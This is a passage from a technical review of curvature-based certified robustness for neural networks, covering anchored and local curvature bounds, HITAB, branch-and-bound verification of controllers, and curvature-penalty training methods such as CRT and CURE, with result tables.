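The theorem assumes that filters move one pixel at a time and wrap around at the image's edges, an assumption few networks meet. The bound still holds for zero padding, because a zero-padded convolution is part of a wrap-around convolution on a larger image, and the bound does not depend on image size. It also holds for larger steps, because they only remove outputs, which cannot increase the norm.

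We still need to compute the norms of the four reshaped matrices. Power iteration would again approach these norms from below, but the matrices are small enough for Gram iteration, which Delattre and coauthors introduced in 2023 for bounding convolutional layers.

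## How to tighten the bound around one input

A curvature constant computed from the weights alone has to hold at the most curved point in the whole input space, and few images lie near that point. A certifier can prove a smaller constant by also using the image. Measuring every change from that image takes the least computation. Restricting the bound to a small ball around the image takes more, and computing the actual Hessian there usually takes more still.

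### Anchored constants

Entesari and colleagues introduced the anchored Lipschitz constant of a function f at an input x, which is the largest value of |f(y) − f(x)| / ‖y − x‖ over all y. The anchored curvature constant is the largest value of the same ratio with the gradient of f in place of f.

For tanh at x = 2, the ratio is the slope of a straight line from (2, 0.964) to another point on the curve. The steepest such line touches the curve at about y = −0.77, and its slope is just under 0.582, the value given in the background section. Anchoring also lowers the curvature constant from 0.77 to about 0.50. The quadratic certificate remains valid with the smaller constant because its proof compares the gradient along the path only with the gradient at x. If tanh is the margin and the boundary is at zero, the certified radius at x = 2 rises from 1.49 to 1.83.

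Neurons gain most when they are saturated, meaning that their pre-activation is far from zero and the activation is almost flat. At z = 0, the anchored Lipschitz constant of tanh is still 1. Entesari and colleagues solve for the anchored constants on a grid of points in advance and look up the value for each neuron. (A strict certificate would have to round these values up.) They then combine the layers with an anchored version of their composition rule. For h(x) = f(g(x)),

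K_h(x) ≤ L_f K_g(x) + ‖Dg(x)‖ · K_f(g(x)) · L_g(x).

The anchored rule replaces the L_g² in the last term of the global rule with the norm of the Jacobian at x times the anchored constant. L_f stays global because perturbing x also moves the point at which f is evaluated. For tanh(tanh(x)) at x = 2, the anchored rule lowers K from 1.54 to 0.53, which raises the certified radius from 0.96 to 1.62.

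Entesari and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on fully connected MNIST networks of different depths, averaging the anchored bounds over the test images. They report that anchoring significantly improved both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds, but they plot the gains at each depth without giving numbers.

Anchored constants have two drawbacks. The certifier must recompute the matrix norms for every image, but computes a global K only once per network. Anchored constants also cannot replace K in Singla and Feizi's convex search, which needs a limit on the Hessian at every point it might visit. For example, the anchored curvature constant of tanh at x = 2 is 0.50, but the second derivative of tanh reaches 0.77 in size at x = 0.66.

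### Local bounds for two-layer networks

In a ball of radius R around the input, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron with incoming weights w changes by at most R‖w‖. Suppose a tanh neuron has a pre-activation of 2, its weights have norm 1, and R is 0.5. The pre-activation then stays between 1.5 and 2.5, where the second derivative of tanh lies between −0.33 and −0.05, compared with −0.77 to 0.77 globally. If increasing the neuron's output lowers the margin, the neuron can add only upward curvature inside this ball, which does no harm.

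Singla and Feizi use these narrower ranges in their matrices N and P for two-layer networks. The table gives the average certificate for sigmoid networks on MNIST. In the last three rows, each network was trained on its own worst-case perturbations.

| Training | Global bound | Local bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5013 | 0.5847 |
| Worst-case, no penalty | 1.0011 | 1.1741 |
| Worst-case, penalty weight 0.01 | 1.5705 | 1.6047 |
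| Worst-case, penalty weight 0.02 | 1.6720 | 1.6831 |

Without a curvature penalty, local bounds increased the average certificate by about 17%. For the standard network, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 54.17% to 58.06%. With a penalty, the average certificate increased by 2% or less, and certified accuracy did not change. Local bounds had little room to improve on the global bound, which for a penalised two-layer network is only about twice the largest curvature measured at test images. The balls are also about three times as wide as for the standard network, so each neuron can take a wider range of values.

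A local curvature bound holds only inside its ball, so the choice of the ball's radius R needs some care. Singla and Feizi start with R equal to the global certificate, compute a local certificate, use it as the new R, and repeat this five times. The first local certificate is larger than the R used to compute it, so it is not yet proved. The second is proved, because it lies within the larger ball where its curvature bound holds. Later rounds alternate in the same way, so stopping after an odd number of rounds may overstate the radius slightly. Keeping the smaller of R and the computed certificate avoids the problem.

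### Local bounds for deeper networks

The Hessian of a deeper network contains products of first and second derivatives from different layers. To tighten the bound for these networks, Singla and Feizi replaced the global limits c₁ and c₂ with the largest slope and the largest second derivative that any neuron in any layer could reach near the input. They found no significant improvement and left those results out. In a network with 1,024 neurons per layer, a single neuron close to its worst value is enough to bring the local limit close to the global one.

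Sharifi and Fazlyab first bound each neuron's pre-activation over the input set, using CROWN or interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values for each neuron from layer to layer. From these ranges they get limits on each neuron's slope and second derivative. Their curvature bound is a sum over layers, as in Singla and Feizi's formula, but each neuron's effect on the output is multiplied by that neuron's own second-derivative limit. They also replace the product of matrix norms with a local version of LipLT.

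LipLT had to change to give local bounds. The global version subtracts a linear function whose slope is the midpoint of the activation's slope range. When neurons have different ranges, this can give a looser bound than subtracting nothing. In a two-neuron example by Sharifi and Fazlyab, the plain product of norms bounds the Lipschitz constant at 6.22, while the midpoint gives 6.56. Subtracting half of each neuron's largest slope gives 6.09, and they prove that this choice is never worse than the plain product. The best possible choice gives 5.96.

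*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) also uses a separate slope range for each neuron and solves a small optimisation problem for each layer, so its computing time grows only linearly with depth. In very small regions, its Lipschitz constants approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the smallest value possible. A certifier could use these constants in place of those from local LipLT, although the method does not bound curvature.

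### Using the actual Hessian

Entesari and Fazlyab call their Hessian-based method from the background section HITAB. Let μ be the size of the most negative eigenvalue of the margin's Hessian at x, or zero if no eigenvalue is negative. Let T be an upper limit on how fast the Hessian can change per unit of input change. For every perturbation δ of length r,

F(x + δ) ≥ F(x) − Gr − ½μr² − (1/6)Tr³.

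The right-hand side decreases as r grows, so bisection finds the certified radius. The quadratic bound subtracts ½Kr² where this one subtracts ½μr² + (1/6)Tr³. The cubic bound is therefore at least as good when

r ≤ 3(K − μ)/T.

The cubic bound works best close to an input where the actual downward curvature is well below K. Further away, the cubic term dominates and the quadratic bound is tighter. HITAB computes the Lipschitz, quadratic and cubic bounds and keeps the best one. The first two add almost no computation because the cubic bound already requires everything they use.

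The next table compares certified radii at x = 2 for a tanh margin with its boundary at 0 and for the same margin minus a constant, which moves the boundary to 1.5. In both cases μ is 0.136 and T is 2, so the cubic bound is better up to a distance of 0.95.

| Method | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, global | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Lipschitz, anchored | 1.66 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic, global K | 1.49 | 0.31 |
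| Quadratic, anchored K | 1.83 | 0.36 |
| Quadratic, local K | 1.49 | 0.44 |
| Cubic | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| True distance | 2.00 | 0.50 |

For the distant boundary, the local bound does not help because its ball includes the point where tanh is most curved. The anchored constant does better because it depends on the average change in slope between x and each other point. For the near boundary, the local and cubic bounds are both better than the anchored one.

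To find T for a whole network, Entesari and Fazlyab derive another composition rule. With one neuron per layer it reads

T_h ≤ T_f L_g³ + 3K_f L_g K_g + L_f T_g.

T depends on the cube of L, so overestimating this Lipschitz constant loosens T more than it loosens K. The activation's second derivative must also change at a limited rate. This rules out the ELU, whose second derivative jumps at zero.

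### Branch and bound

Branch and bound finds the largest output over a box to within a chosen tolerance. It first computes an upper bound for the box and uses the output at the box's centre as a lower bound. It then splits the box with the highest upper bound in two, often across its longest side, and bounds both halves. It repeats this until the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound differ by less than the tolerance. Smaller boxes have tighter bounds because halving every side halves the Lipschitz term and divides the quadratic remainder by four and the cubic remainder by eight.

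Sharifi and Fazlyab tested this with a tolerance of 0.01 on two neural controllers, one for a double integrator (a system with two state variables) and one for the six-variable quadrotor from the background section.

| Controller | Bound | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Lipschitz | 1,900 | 0.95 s |
| Double integrator | Gradient and local K | 600 | 0.40 s |
| Quadrotor | Lipschitz | 4,890,000 | 679 s |
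| Quadrotor | Gradient and local K | 930,000 | 386 s |

The gradient-based method did better even though it used looser Lipschitz constants, which came from local LipLT. The Lipschitz method used LipSDP, which finds tight constants by solving a large convex problem. Sharifi and Fazlyab also tested the gradient-based method with LipSDP's constants. On the quadrotor, this reduced the number of branches to 460,000 and the time to 181 seconds, including 7.4 seconds for LipSDP. On the double integrator, running LipSDP took more time than it saved.

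The method slows down sharply with depth. For small random tanh networks with two inputs between −1 and 1, its running time rose from 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer to 1.9 seconds with two and 47.5 seconds with three. A competing method that encloses the outputs in curved sets (polynomial zonotopes) took 0.17 seconds with three, but its enclosure was looser.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested HITAB on a quadrotor controller of the same size. The next table adds the time per branch to the results in the background section.

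| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Time | Time per 1,000 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient and local K | 908,000 | 320 s | 0.35 s |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 119,700 | 109 s | 0.91 s |
| 0.001 | Gradient and local K | 1,613,000 | 555 s | 0.34 s |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 434,800 | 531 s | 1.22 s |

HITAB's branches take about three times as long because each one requires computing a Hessian and its extreme eigenvalue. HITAB saved 24 seconds at the finer tolerance, which is less than the variation between runs. Entesari and Fazlyab expect the Hessian to help most on small boxes, but the share of branches saved was smaller at the finer tolerance (73%, compared with 87% at the coarser one). Better Lipschitz constants may help as much as the Hessian. In Sharifi and Fazlyab's experiments, the gradient-based method with LipSDP took 455 seconds at the finer tolerance, although the two papers may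 have used different machines.

HITAB's implementation runs on a CPU, and its designers expect a GPU version to be much faster. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) bound many boxes at once on a GPU, using limits on second and third derivatives. They verify networks used to prove that a controlled system is stable, and report that these limits make verification significantly faster. Their six test systems, including a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a robot arm, also have few state variables.

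### What carries over to image classifiers

Input splitting produces far too many pieces for images, as the background section showed, and each split also tightens the bound much less than it does in low dimensions. For a cube with n equal sides, the quadratic remainder is proportional to the squared distance from the centre to a corner. Halving one side removes three quarters of that side's share, or 0.75/n of the total remainder. This reduction is 12.5% in six dimensions but only 0.02% for a CIFAR-10 image.

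The bounds for a single ball carry over because they need no splitting. Test radii for images are often small, which suits local bounds. At an l2 radius of 36/255, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron whose weights have norm 1 can change by at most about 0.14. Convolutional layers are harder because giving every neuron its own slope limit breaks the repeated structure of a convolution. The guaranteed, quickly computed norm bounds from *Fantastic Four* then no longer apply directly.

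The cubic bound is less promising for wide networks. HITAB's rule for T adds up the previous layer's constants, weighted by the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights. If those weights are equal in size and have norm 1, their absolute values add up to about 6 for the quadrotor controller's 32 neurons per layer and to 32 for 1,024 neurons. This sum multiplies part of the bound at every layer. The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 margin is also large, with 9.4 million entries. Power iteration can estimate its most negative eigenvalue without computing the full matrix, but may underestimate μ and so overstate the certified radius. For l-infinity perturbations, HITAB's bound multiplies the Hessian term by the number of inputs, which is 6 for the quadrotor and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

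Other verifiers split on neurons instead of inputs. GenBaB (Zhouxing Shi and coauthors, 2025) does this for smooth activations by dividing the range of a neuron's pre-activation into intervals and bounding the activation more tightly on each. The number of possible splits depends on the number of neurons, which can also be very large, but the verifier can focus on the neurons that loosen the bound most.

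GenBaB builds on linear bounds like those of CROWN, which can be tighter over a whole region than a curvature bound but take longer to compute. Sharifi and Fazlyab tried both kinds in the same input-splitting algorithm, for one time step of the double integrator. CROWN needed only one piece per problem but took 3.3 seconds, while the gradient and curvature bound needed 3.5 pieces on average and took 0.04 seconds. With only two inputs, the extra pieces add little computation, so the bound that is faster to compute gives the shorter total time.

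## How to train a network with a small curvature bound

Changing the network usually helps more than tightening the bound. For an ordinary two-layer sigmoid network on MNIST, local bounds raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 by about 4 points. When Singla and Feizi added a small curvature penalty to the training loss, certified accuracy using the global bound alone rose 29 points to 83.53%.

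The closed-form certificate reaches a radius ρ only if the curvature bound K is below 2(F − Gρ)/ρ². With a margin F of 10 and a slope G of 5, K has to be below 60 for a radius of 0.5 and below 1.7 for a radius of 1.58, the larger of the two radii tested on MNIST. Four-layer networks trained without a penalty had an average bound of 344,000, so a radius of 0.5 would require a margin above 43,000. Ordinary three- and four-layer networks therefore had a certified accuracy of 0%.

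### Adding the bound to the loss

Singla and Feizi train on the loss ℓ + γK, where ℓ is the cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), γ is the penalty weight, and K is their curvature bound for the margin between the correct class and one rival. The image therefore affects K only by determining which two classes are compared.

Computing the curvature bound K takes matrix products, absolute values and operator norms. Standard software had no derivative for the operator norm, so the researchers supplied one. If v is the unit vector that W stretches most and u is the unit vector in the direction of Wv, the derivative of ‖W‖ with respect to W is the matrix uvᵀ. For a matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, this derivative is 1 for the entry 3 and zero for every other entry. A penalty on the norm therefore shrinks the 3 and leaves the 1 unchanged until the two are equal.

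Scaling down all the scores would also reduce K without improving any certificate, but the cross-entropy discourages this because it rises when the margins shrink. Brau and colleagues similarly note that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 have correct but near-zero certificates if the loss does not penalize small margins.

The penalty works even though the bound is loose. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that many certified defences succeed with a loose bound that is fast to compute, because the network is trained against that bound. They use the same idea to tighten a local Lipschitz bound.

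The next table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for sigmoid networks on MNIST. The last row shows the result of combining the penalty with a form of adversarial training.

| Training | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.17% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with projected gradient descent | 93.37% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty, weight 0.01 | 83.53% | 88.33% | 89.61% |
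| Penalty, weight 0.01, and worst-case points | 95.59% | 94.99% | 93.41% |

The penalty alone reduced clean accuracy by 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 points for networks with two, three and four layers. Much of the gain in certified accuracy probably came from making robustness easier to prove. With four layers, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 83.27% to 91.71%, while the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy shrank from 83 points to 2.

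### Training on worst-case points

Singla and Feizi call the combined method Curvature-based Robust Training (CRT). For each training image, CRT runs their convex search for the point with the lowest margin inside a ball and computes the cross-entropy at that point instead of at the image. It then adds γK to this loss, as before.

Without the penalty, the search hardly moves the image in a deep network. The slope of the margin at the point the search returns equals η times that point's distance from the image, and η must be at least K for the problem to be convex. If the slope is 10 and K is 344,000, the distance is at most 0.00003, so the network is effectively trained on the original images. The measured accuracy under projected gradient descent at radius 0.5 fits this explanation.

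| Layers | Standard training | Worst-case points, no penalty | CRT, weight 0.01 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.28% | 96.17% | 96.28% | 96.26% |
| 3 | 85.19% | 90.26% | 95.70% | 96.14% |
| 4 | 83.27% | 83.04% | 94.65% | 96.26% |

With four layers, training on worst-case points without the curvature penalty was no better than standard training. With three and four layers, CRT was slightly less accurate under attack than ordinary adversarial training, but it adds a robustness certificate.

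The main table of average certificates contains an error. For three layers, it lists the same values for CRT as for the penalty alone, 0.398 for CROWN and 1.078 for the curvature certificate. The appendix gives 0.396 and 1.241 for CRT, so training on worst-case points increased the curvature certificate's average radius. That radius also rose from 0.847 to 1.547 for two layers, but only from 1.053 to 1.062 for four. These averages come from 150 correctly classified images, so small differences mean little.

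### The comparison at radius 1.58

Singla and Feizi compared CRT on softplus networks with two earlier certified training methods, COAP and CROWN-IBP, which they group as interval-based. The table shows the better of these two at each depth. Both earlier methods did best with ReLU.

| Layers | CRT, clean | CRT, certified | Best baseline, clean | Best baseline, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
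| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

The l2 norm puts the baselines at a disadvantage. Singla and Feizi's overview of methods lists the original version of COAP under the l-infinity norm. CROWN-IBP relies partly on intervals, which describe boxes better than balls. For example, if a first layer has 1,024 neurons, each with a weight vector of norm 1, and the input moves by at most ρ, each neuron's interval is exact, but the box formed by all the intervals has corners 32ρ from its centre. If the layer's operator norm is 2, its output vector can move by at most 2ρ.

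CRT's certificates also cover only the second-placed class. Singla and Feizi allowed for this when comparing CRT with randomised smoothing by using a two-class version of smoothing. They describe no such adjustment for COAP and CROWN-IBP, which normally have to rule out every rival. CRT's certified accuracy against all nine rivals could therefore be lower than reported. In the other direction, the certificate understates the provable radius when the exactness test fails.

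CRT's advantage was much smaller in the other tests. On MNIST at radius 0.5, it led the better baseline by 4.1, 3.8 and 2.9 points for two, three and four layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it led by 5.8, 4.7 and 1.5 points at radius 1.58, and by only 0.6 points for four layers at radius 0.5. Two-class smoothing on the sigmoid networks certified 93.7% to 94.0% of MNIST images at radius 0.5, which is less than CRT for two and three layers and slightly more for four, although smoothing's guarantee holds only with high probability. CRT seems strong for shallow networks, with an advantage that shrinks as depth loosens the bound.

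### Rewarding large certified radii

The purpose of a small K is to give a large certified radius, so the loss could include the radius directly. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) does this for Lipschitz radii with a method called CRM. For each correctly classified image, CRM adds a term to the loss that decreases as the radius grows. The radius is the smallest value of F/L over all rivals, and CRM replaces this minimum with a smooth approximation so that every rival influences the training.

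Entesari and colleagues describe the same loss with the curvature radius r. One possible term is e^(−r), which gives most weight to images with small radii. Differentiating the equation (K/2)r² + Gr = F shows how the radius responds to small changes in its ingredients:

dr = (dF − r dG − ½r² dK) / (G + Kr).

At r = 36/255, or about 0.14, reducing K by 1 increases the radius about a hundredth as much as increasing F by 1, and about a fourteenth as much as reducing G by 1. Rewarding a larger radius during training reflects these differences, while a penalty on K treats every image alike. But K starts in the thousands in an ordinary deep network, so it must still fall a long way before the other two terms matter.

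Using the radius in training takes more computing time because it requires the gradient of the margin at every training image, for each rival class, and training must then differentiate through those gradients. A global K only has to be computed once per weight update. Entesari and colleagues therefore used the plain penalty in their experiments.

### Building from 1-Lipschitz layers

The composition rule multiplies Lipschitz constants across layers, so a penalty on K can become very large in a deep network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvature constants, and training can skip the LipLT calculation.

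SLL, a design by Araujo and coauthors, builds such layers in the form x − WᵀTσ(Wx), where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. With a single neuron, W and T are just numbers w and t, and the layer's slope is 1 − tw²σ′. If σ is tanh, σ′ lies between 0 and 1, so the layer's slope stays between −1 and 1 whenever tw² is at most 2. Larger layers need the matrix version of this condition, and choosing T to suit W guarantees it throughout training. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that a layer's true Lipschitz constant may be below 1, in which case a stack of such layers can shrink differences between inputs too much.

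Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, avoid the product in another way. They fix the norms of the convolutional and fully connected layers at 1 and sum separate penalties on the sharpness of each activation and the logarithm of each normalisation layer's scale. This sum is easier to train with than the product, but it does not directly penalise a proven K. They measured robustness with attacks.

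### Results on CIFAR-10

Singla and Feizi tested fully connected sigmoid networks on CIFAR-10 with the penalty alone. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 14.10% to 26.50% for two layers, from 0% to 18.28% for three and from 0% to 21.07% for four. The penalty also raised clean accuracy slightly for three and four layers, to 50.31% and 48.28%, perhaps by reducing overfitting. The four-layer network classified 40.10% of images correctly under attack, but almost half of those images had no certificate.

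Entesari and colleagues used smaller radii, their own bound and larger networks. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three l2 radii, averaged over two training runs.

| Network | Training | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 6 layers | Standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.60% |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.10% | 52.09% | 40.80% | 29.17% |
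| Convolutional, 8 layers | Standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 1-Lipschitz | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

On the fully connected network, the curvature penalty beat CRM at every radius without reducing clean accuracy. The convolutional network was 18 points more accurate than the fully connected one under standard training, but worse on every measure when trained with either CRM or the curvature penalty. The bounds are probably looser for this deeper network, which would make training restrict it more than robustness requires. CRM may also have been poorly tuned for it, so the curvature penalty's 13-point lead over CRM at 36/255 is weak evidence that curvature beats Lipschitz training on convolutional networks.

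Results also vary between runs or settings by more than some of these differences. The six-layer network that Entesari and colleagues used for attack certificates has the same architecture as the one in the table and was also trained with a curvature penalty. However, its clean accuracy was about 6 points lower, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 was about 5 points lower. They do not explain the gap or report the spread of the two runs behind each average.

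### Setting the penalty weight

The best weight depends on the radius being certified. For Singla and Feizi's MNIST networks, 0.01 was at or near the best value at radius 0.5. At radius 1.58, the same weight gave certified accuracies of only 14.21% with three layers and 6.25% with four, far below the baselines. With three layers, raising the weight to 0.05 gave the 57.78% reported above. With four layers, certified accuracy was 29.64% at weight 0.03, 44.44% at 0.05 and 53.19% at 0.07. Accuracy was still rising at 0.07, the largest weight tried, so a larger weight might have done better.

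Entesari and colleagues adjust the weight automatically. After each batch of 256 images, they add 0.05 × (A − 0.6) to it, where A is a running average of training accuracy. They also keep the weight from falling below 0.01. (Their printed formula takes a minimum where this requires a maximum.) If A is 70%, the weight rises by 0.005 per batch, or about 1 per pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. It stops rising when A falls to 60%. This probably explains why both penalised networks without 1-Lipschitz layers had clean accuracies of 61% to 62%. The convolutional network's 19-point loss was therefore partly a result of choosing a 60% target, and a higher target might have preserved more accuracy but reduced the certified radius.

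Too large a penalty weight makes the network underfit. Four-layer sigmoid networks trained on MNIST with the penalty alone illustrate this at radius 0.5.

| Penalty weight | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Average certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.39% | 83.27% | 0% | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 97.41% | 91.71% | 89.61% | 1.053 |
| 0.03 | 96.24% | 90.40% | 88.14% | 1.307 |
| 0.05 | 95.36% | 89.10% | 87.09% | 1.361 |
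| 0.07 | 95.23% | 88.03% | 85.93% | 1.279 |

As the penalty weight increases from 0.01, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack fall together, staying about 2 points apart. A tighter proof could raise certified accuracy by at most 2 points, so increasing the weight further mainly lowers accuracy. A large gap between the two would be a reason to increase the weight. The average certificate is a poor guide for choosing the weight because it keeps rising until the weight reaches 0.05, as images that were already safe at radius 0.5 get larger radii.

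A loose bound makes underfitting worse. In CRT networks with a proven bound of about 5, the measured curvature was 2.8 with two layers, 1.5 with three and 1.0 with four. Their clean accuracies were 98.57%, 97.99% and 97.07% respectively. The deeper networks had to be flatter than necessary to reach that bound because it overstated their curvature more. Fazlyab and colleagues give the same reason for using accurate Lipschitz bounds in training, and Yu and colleagues suggest that too little curvature in the activations limits what a network can represent.

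The choice of which curvature to penalise also matters. Entesari and colleagues penalise a bound for the whole vector of scores, which can include curvature that all the scores share and that doesn't affect any margin. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows for a related last-layer measure that a valid curvature bound can still be a poor training penalty for this kind of reason. Singla and Feizi's penalty uses the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix, which removes any part the rows share.

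### How much of the gain comes from a smaller Lipschitz constant

A penalty on K also shrinks L, because both bounds depend on the norms of the weight matrices. In the earlier example with three tanh layers, halving every weight reduced K by a factor of 37 and L from 8 to 1. Much of the robustness of a network trained with this penalty might therefore come from smaller slopes.

The curvature certificate beat the Lipschitz one at every test image on the penalised six-layer CIFAR-10 network, but the penalty may also have made that network's L much smaller. Entesari and colleagues do not report the network's certified accuracy under the Lipschitz certificate alone, which would help to separate the two effects.

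Singla and Feizi's CROWN results are indirect evidence that the penalty reduces slopes as well as curvature. CROWN does not use K, yet with a penalty weight of 0.01 its average certificate rose from 0.195 to 0.406 for four-layer sigmoid networks and from 0.036 to 0.348 for tanh networks. The penalty therefore made the networks easier to certify in general.

The SLL comparison comes closest to isolating curvature, because the bound on L is 1 with or without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points at 36/255, 4.3 at 72/255 and 5.1 at 108/255, while clean accuracy fell by 4.0 points. On the fully connected network, the lead over CRM was 9.4, 16.1 and 16.6 points. The networks and losses differ, so the ratio of these gains doesn't measure curvature's share of the improvement. The penalty may also have reduced the SLL network's actual slopes below the limit of 1.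 Still, the smaller gains with SLL suggest that a good part of the improvement elsewhere came from controlling L.

No independent group seems to have repeated either set of experiments. Entesari and colleagues come closest to replicating the 2020 results, since they obtained large certified gains with a different bound and larger networks. The follow-up by Entesari and Fazlyab uses curvature bounds to verify controllers, not for training.

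## How to reduce measured curvature without a proof

Proven curvature bounds get looser with depth, and a ReLU network has no finite curvature bound. Researchers who don't need a certificate instead measure how much the gradient changes near each training image and penalise that change. This works with standard architectures, but the network's robustness can then be tested only with attacks.

### Adversarial training flattens the loss

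Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They compared the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input before and after this extra training, averaged over 100 test images. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large at first, and the extra training shrank them sharply.

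A ReLU network's scores have a zero Hessian inside each linear piece, so the researchers measured the change in the loss gradient over a finite step, (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h, which also picks up the kinks the step crosses. This measured curvature depends on h.

A flatter loss makes simple attacks almost as effective as elaborate ones, because an attacker gains little by recomputing a gradient that hardly changes between steps. For l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) but only 0.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). After the extra training, it kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

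Their quadratic model of the loss links this to robustness. Its lower estimate of the distance to misclassification is the closed-form radius with c, ‖g‖ and ν in place of F, G and K. Here c is the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, g is the loss gradient, and ν is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, with unit eigenvector u. An upper estimate comes from walking straight along u:

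(|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1).

When c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and gᵀu = 0.5, the distance lies between 1 and 2 for ν close to zero, between 0.62 and 0.78 for ν = 2, and between 0.36 and 0.40 for ν = 10. Higher curvature lowers both bounds if c and g stay fixed, but in practice training changes curvature, c and g together.

### Penalising the change in gradient

Low curvature might be what makes adversarially trained networks robust, or only a by-product of the training. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers curvature without using adversarial examples, and called the method CURE. They started from the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. Since few eigenvalues are large, most random directions would reveal little, so CURE uses a single direction that tends to be highly curved:

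penalty = γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², where z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖.

They fine-tuned ordinary networks with this penalty for 20 epochs, raising the step size h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 1.5 changes each of the 3,072 values by about 7/255, close to the attack size of 8/255 used in the tests. The paper mentions a scale of 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would be a small fraction of one brightness level. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD as the attack.

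| Network and test | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE as on a par with adversarial training, which is generous because it trails by 7.4 and 4.4 points. On SVHN, at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% against a previously published 33%. They suggest that the gap arises because adversarial training may also reduce higher-order effects that a quadratic model leaves out, or because they chose γ and h poorly. Still, CURE gave a network with no robustness most of the robustness that adversarial training achieves.

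Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also present CURE as faster than adversarial training, because the penalty needs two backward passes while a strong attack needs about ten. The speedup depends on the number of attack steps. Srinivas and colleagues timed both methods on a ResNet-18, using only three attack steps for adversarial training, and each took about 500 seconds per epoch, compared with 100 for standard training. Part of CURE's advantage is that it can start from a network that is already trained.

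### Local linearity, the Hessian norm and normalised curvature

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the linear approximation instead of the change in gradient. For each training image, they search the ball of radius ε for the perturbation δ that makes

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

as large as possible. For a quadratic loss this error is ½|δᵀHδ|, so it measures curvature, and for a real network it includes the higher-order effects too. They add a second penalty on |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, the change that the gradient predicts for the same δ. This keeps the slope small as well, which CURE does not ask for directly.

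A perturbation in the ball can raise the loss by at most the largest approximation error plus the largest predicted change. This bound would be a guarantee at the training images if the search always found the true maximum, but the search uses gradient steps and can miss it. Qin and colleagues report that it needs far fewer steps than adversarial training.

Mustafa and colleagues penalise the gradient norm and the Hessian norm of each margin. Their theorem requires the largest Hessian norm in a ball, but they use the norm at the training image instead, assuming that the margin is roughly quadratic nearby. Automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian H by a vector in about the time of an ordinary backward pass, without writing the matrix out. For each rival class, ten steps of gradient ascent find a vector v that H stretches strongly, and training then lowers ‖Hv‖ with v held fixed.

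The method was tested only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, against the stronger of two 50-step PGD attacks with ten random restarts. It gave more robustness than a gradient penalty alone, though on MNIST this held only for perturbations larger than 4. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave less robustness than adversarial training for perturbations up to 4. The evaluation, which the paper describes as preliminary, provides little evidence about larger images.

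Srinivas and colleagues avoid computing Hessians during training. They lower normalised curvature, the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm, mainly through the activation function. Their centred softplus is

(1/β) · ln((1 + e^(βz))/2),

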